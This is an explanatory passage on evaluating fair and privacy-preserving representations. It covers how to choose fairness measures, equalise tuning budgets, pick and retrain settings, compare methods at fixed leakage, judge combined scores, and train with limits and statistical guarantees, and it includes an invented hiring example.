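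Hu and colleagues suggest randomisation as a remedy. In the example, the company could assign a random third of people to A and the rest to C, for an average error of 0.20 and an average leakage of 0.17. This is better than B on average, but the people assigned to A still have a leakage of 0.40, which is over the limit. A face recognition system could not do this, because it has to compare templates made by the same model.

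Training may also fail to find the minimum for a given weight, and a sweep over weights can sometimes reveal this. With exact minima, raising the weight can never raise the privacy loss. Suppose one model has the smallest weighted sum of losses at a low weight and another has the smallest at a high weight. Only the weight on privacy has changed, so the second model's privacy loss can't be higher than the first's. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment on tweets, however, an attacker's accuracy at predicting race rose by about four points when the weight went from 1 to 3. Either training missed the minimum, or the training adversary's performance did not reliably predict that of later attackers, or the difference was chance.

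### Decisions to make before training

Researchers should name the attribute, the attackers and the fairness measure before they see any results, because there are so many measures to choose from. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, list nine ways of combining results across groups and three across task labels, which makes 27 fairness measures from the true positive rate alone. They also show two versions of a profession classifier, saved at different points in the same training run. For paralegals, the earlier version treats the groups more equally but has a lower true positive rate for every group. Someone who chose the measure after seeing these results could call either version fairer.

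A comparison also needs to use the same attackers and operating point for every method. Öztürk and colleagues reviewed earlier work on face templates and found that some studies used a single attacker, while others took the best of three or four. One study reported recognition accuracy at a threshold that accepts one in ten pairs of different people, and another at a threshold that accepts as few as one in 100,000. Because of these differences, readers cannot rank the methods from their published figures.

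Differences in data preparation can also distort comparisons. Han and colleagues, who built the Fair Fairness Benchmark, found that the accuracies reported in five earlier papers differed by up to 17 points on the Adult dataset and 9 points on German Credit. They attribute the gaps to differences in preprocessing and in the split between training and test data. Most of the accuracy losses from removal described so far are much smaller than 17 points, so every method has to run on identically prepared data.

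Every method, including the ordinary model without removal, also needs the same tuning budget. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* spent more than 10,000 GPU hours tuning fairness methods and an ordinary model on seven image datasets. Most of the fairness methods did not significantly outperform the ordinary model when accuracy was considered as well as fairness. The optimiser, its learning rate and the pretrained weights clearly affected fairness. If a study tunes these for its own method but leaves the baseline at its defaults, it may credit the privacy or fairness loss with a gain that came from the tuning.

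Hyperparameter values that work well on one dataset can't be assumed to work on another. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) found no evidence that any hyperparameter choices are fair or unfair everywhere. Methods tuned with the same number of settings can also use different amounts of computation. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) drew 50 random hyperparameter settings for each of 20 combinations of model and method, but one fairness method took about ten times as long to train as its base model. They suggest that extra computation may explain why some fairness methods were more accurate than models with no fairness constraint. It seems best to report both the number of settings and the total training time.

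### Choosing settings and retraining them

Results should be reported on different people from those used to choose the setting, because the choice can fail to carry over. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation* sorts each selected model by whether accuracy rose or fell for each group compared with the ordinary model. For LAFTR, which trains a representation against an adversary, the validation and test categories matched on only three of the seven datasets. On three test sets, the better-off group had gained and the worse-off group had lost, which the selection procedure was meant to prevent.

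The rule for choosing a model matters as much as the data. Han, Baldwin and Cohn compared INLP, which deletes directions from the representation, with three adversarial methods on predicting people's professions from short biographies. They applied several selection rules on validation data and scored each chosen model by its distance from 100% accuracy and 100% fairness on test data, where a smaller distance is better.

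| Rule for choosing the setting | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness, losing at most 10 points of accuracy | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |
| Shortest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |

Each of the four methods ranks first under one of these rules. Researchers should therefore decide in advance on a rule that suits the intended use. For instance, an owner with a legal limit on leakage should choose the most useful setting below that limit.

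After choosing a setting, researchers should retrain it with several new seeds and report only those runs. The run that led them to choose it probably scored well partly by chance, and averaging it with the new runs would keep some of that chance advantage in the reported result.

Publishing every setting, including the failures, lets readers apply their own rule for choosing among them. Han, Baldwin and Cohn recommend publishing a confusion matrix for each group, which counts how often the model predicted each label for people with each true label. For a yes/no task and two groups, this takes eight numbers per setting, and readers can compute accuracy, the demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap from them. Even for 28 professions and four groups, it takes about 3,000 numbers, far fewer than the number of examples in the test set. Leakage needs its own columns, one for each attacker,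 because the confusion matrices don't measure it.

### Comparing methods at the same level

Two methods are hard to compare if one hides more and the other performs better. Holding one measure fixed solves this. Öztürk and colleagues, for example, compared each method's best recognition accuracy among settings with at most 52.5% gender leakage. TEMPER accepted 82.4% of photograph pairs of the same person, and the best earlier method 76.7%. One can also set a minimum accuracy and compare the lowest leakage each method reaches. If a method has no setting near the chosen level, its cell in the table should stay empty, because interpolating between settings assumes a smooth curve that may not exist.

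Cruz and Hardt found that earlier comparisons of fairness methods had often ignored this. The older method, postprocessing, gives each group its own decision threshold to equalize error rates across groups. Studies usually made postprocessing close the gap in error rates completely but let newer methods leave some of it, which made the newer methods look more accurate. The methods also started from different underlying models. Cruz and Hardt's correction has three steps.

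1. They take every trained model, including those trained for fairness, and set the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy with no limit on the gap. They call this "unprocessing", and it shows how good the model's underlying scores are.
2. They pick the single model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing on validation data.
3. They reset that model's thresholds to give the best accuracy at each permitted gap, and compare it on test data with all the original models.

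On five large census datasets, with 1,000 models each, this one model matched or beat all the others at every gap. This is consistent with a theorem that postprocessing is close to optimal when the scores are close to the best possible predictions. The result may not extend to images and text, which the study did not test, or to small datasets, where group thresholds are harder to estimate. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* compared two postprocessing methods, and which one was more robust depended on the dataset.

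If a study argues that removing gender makes decisions fairer, it should include postprocessing as a control, so that readers can see whether thresholds on the ordinary model would have achieved the same gap between groups with less loss of utility. Postprocessing doesn't hide the sensitive attribute, because it leaves the representation unchanged and needs each person's group at decision time. The other controls are the unadjusted ordinary model and a label-free reduction, such as keeping fewer dimensions.

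A report should give each group's error rates alongside the gap between groups. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that methods for tabular data often improve results for the disadvantaged group but make them significantly worse for the advantaged one. The gap alone doesn't show this trade-off, and readers will differ on whether it is acceptable.

### A filled-in example

The table below shows an invented comparison for the hiring model from the beginning. Before training, the researchers chose gender as the sensitive attribute, the equal opportunity gap as the fairness measure, four families of attacker and a leakage limit of 60%. They tried 40 settings of each method and used validation data to pick the most accurate one within the limit. They then retrained it with ten new seeds and tested it on 30,000 other applicants. The ordinary model had the same budget but no leakage limit.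 The 95% intervals account for variation from both the seeds and the sampling of test applicants.

| | No removal | Fewer dimensions | Adversary | Deleted directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.0% ± 0.5 | 73.3% ± 0.7 | 79.6% ± 0.9 | 79.5% ± 0.6 |
| Leakage, strongest attacker | 80% ± 1 | 58% ± 1 | 58% ± 2 | 59% ± 1 |
| Qualified women selected | 70% ± 2 | 60% ± 2 | 68% ± 3 | 74% ± 3 |
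| Qualified men selected | 85% ± 2 | 70% ± 2 | 77% ± 3 | 78% ± 3 |
| Equal opportunity gap, points | 15 ± 3 | 10 ± 3 | 9 ± 4 | 4 ± 4 |
| Unqualified women selected | 10% ± 1 | 20% ± 2 | 14% ± 2 | 15% ± 2 |
| Unqualified men selected | 15% ± 1 | 22% ± 2 | 17% ± 2 | 20% ± 2 |

The adversary narrowed the gap from 15 points to 9 by lowering the selection rate for qualified men by 8 points, while the rate for qualified women stayed about the same. A control that kept fewer dimensions and used no gender labels narrowed the gap almost as much, so the narrowing may come from losing information in general. The adversary's clear advantage was that it kept 6 more points of accuracy than this control at the same leakage.

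Deleting directions looks fairer still, with a gap of 4 points instead of 9 and nearly the same accuracy and leakage. However, the interval for that 5-point difference is roughly −1 to 11 points, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two treats women and men more equally. Because base rates differ between women and men, a complete report would also give the conditional leakage.

### Scores that combine several measures

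A single number makes methods easy to rank, but the ranking can depend on choices unrelated to the models, such as the scale used for leakage. One such number is the distance from an ideal point with no error and no leakage. Models A, B and C above have distances of 0.41, 0.32 and 0.25, so C is best and A is worst. If leakage is instead expressed as balanced accuracy above 50%, its values halve to 0.20, 0.125 and 0.025. The distances become 0.22, 0.24 and 0.25, and the order reverses.

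Moving the ideal point can have the same effect on real results. In the last row of the biographies table, A-ADV is closest to 100% accuracy and 100% fairness. But the ordinary model reaches only about 82% accuracy, which would be an equally sensible target. Measured from 82% accuracy and 100% fairness, the same test results put ADV first, at 23.8, ahead of A-ADV at 24.5 and DADV at 24.8. (Choosing the settings again with the new target might change the order once more.)

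Weighted rankings have another weakness when their scale depends on the results being compared. Paul and colleagues rescale utility, fairness and privacy so that the worst model in their grid gets 0% on each measure and the best gets 100%, then take a weighted average. Suppose we score A, B and C this way, with a weight of 0.6 on error and 0.4 on leakage, then add a failed run D with an error of 0.50 and leakage of 0.40.

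| Model | Score before adding D | Score after adding D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 |
| B | 37 | 62 |
| C | 40 | 78 |
| D | – | 0 |

Adding D moves A from first place to third, even though nobody would use D. D widens the error scale, so the difference in error between A and C counts for much less. A researcher could cause such a change without noticing, by extending a sweep to loss weights at which training fails.

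The scores are also relative to the models tested, although they look absolute. In classifying celebrities' ages, a model with 70.3% leakage scores 100% on privacy because no model in Paul and colleagues' grid leaked less.

The hypervolume is safer in this respect. It is the area of the plot, out to a fixed reference point, in which every point is worse on both measures than some setting of the method. Adding a bad setting doesn't change it. Changing the units multiplies every method's area by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking can still depend on the reference point. Suppose one method offers only A and another only C. With the reference point at error 0.30 and leakage 0.50, their areas are 0.020 and 0.023, so C is slightly ahead. Moving the reference leakage to 1 changes the areas to 0.120 and 0.048, which puts A well ahead.

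Han, Baldwin and Cohn propose a related area score for whole trade-off curves, which avoids choosing one setting per method. DADV scores highest on the biographies with 44.5, just ahead of A-ADV with 44.0. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* also summarises its results as an area. But the full area includes regions that no owner would accept, such as those with very low accuracy, so Han, Baldwin and Cohn also offer a version restricted to acceptable levels. Any such score should use scales and reference points chosen independently of the results, and should appear next to the individual settings.

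### Setting a limit instead of a weight

An owner who knows the level they need can train for it directly, which Ramirez and colleagues recommend for requirements that are not negotiable. Others can then check whether a stated limit on leakage or on the fairness gap is met. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as raising the limit would, but it can be mistaken for ordinary tuning.

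Their illustration is the Lagrangian method, which still uses a weight but adjusts it during training:

new weight = max(0, old weight + step size × (measured gap − permitted gap))

Suppose the permitted gap is 0.10, the weight is 2 and the step size is 5. A measured gap of 0.16 raises the weight to 2.3. If the gap later falls to 0.07, the weight drops to 2.15 and the task again has more influence on training. In one test, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. The method hit that target across a wide range of step sizes, but none of the fixed weights in the sweep did. The method can also reach settings such as B that weighted sums miss, though Ramirez and colleagues' non-convex example required a more elaborate, damped update of the weight.

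A model can meet a limit on the training data and still violate it on data from new people, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge. If the limit is set on the training adversary's success, it applies only to that adversary.

*Controllable Guarantees* addresses the second problem by limiting the mutual information between the representation and the attribute, and proves that this limit also caps the demographic parity gap of every decision rule that uses the representation. The limit has to be strict to be useful. For two groups of equal size, a standard inequality shows that 0.005 nats of information, less than 1% of the attribute's entropy, still allow a parity gap of up to 10 percentage points. Its method trains with an upper bound on the information, and the paper criticises adversarial training for minimising a lower bound, which can be far below the true value. But in practice researchers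 estimate the upper bound from data, and the estimate can be too low for new people.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) add a statistical test in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. The user of their method, FRG, sets a limit on the parity gap, such as 8 points, and a permitted failure rate, such as 10%.

1. FRG sets part of the training data aside and trains a representation on the rest, using a Lagrangian weight to stay within the limit.
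2. It trains a new adversary to predict the attribute from the finished representation. The adversary maximises the covariance between its yes/no answers and the attribute, because this covariance divided by the attribute's variance equals the parity gap (apart from its sign).
3. It applies the adversary to the data set aside and computes a confidence interval for the adversary's own parity gap.
4. If the whole interval is within the limit, FRG returns the representation. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". It does not try again on the same test data, since repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck.

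Suppose the held-out data contain 2,000 women and 2,000 men, and the adversary predicts "man" for 49% of the women and 52% of the men. The gap is 3 points, with an interval from about 0.4 to 5.6 points. The representation passes if the limit is 8 points and fails if it is 4. With fewer than about 850 people per group, it could not pass the 4-point limit even if the measured gap were zero, assuming the adversary predicts "man" about half the time.

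If every possible decision rule has a parity gap of at most 8 points, no attacker can predict a two-group attribute with more than 54% balanced accuracy. The guarantee therefore covers privacy as well as parity, but it depends on three assumptions that Luo and colleagues state. The people in the data and those the model will be used on must be drawn independently from the same population. The sample must be large enough for the t-test behind the interval to be valid. The adversary must be the best possible one, which FRG can only approximate. A linear adversary, for example, would pass the face templates edited with LEACE, even though a neural network can still identify gender from them.

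The failure rate counts "No Solution Found" as a success. If FRG returned a representation in only 10% of runs, every one of those representations could break the limit and the failure rate would still be within a permitted 10%. This was not a concern in the experiments, because FRG returned a representation in at least 90% of runs.

Luo and colleagues trained each method on 20 random training sets from census and health data. FRG stayed within its permitted failure rate of 10%, while LAFTR and several other methods met the limit on validation data but often broke it on test data. Twenty runs are few for this purpose, since even a method that never failed in them could have a true failure rate of up to 14%.

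FARE, the method that sorts people into cells with identical vectors, does not need to assume an ideal adversary. It stayed within the requested limits in these experiments, but the gaps it could certify were often several times larger than those limits. An owner who wants a guarantee currently has to choose between a loose one that covers every attacker and a tighter one that depends on the strength of the adversary used in the test.
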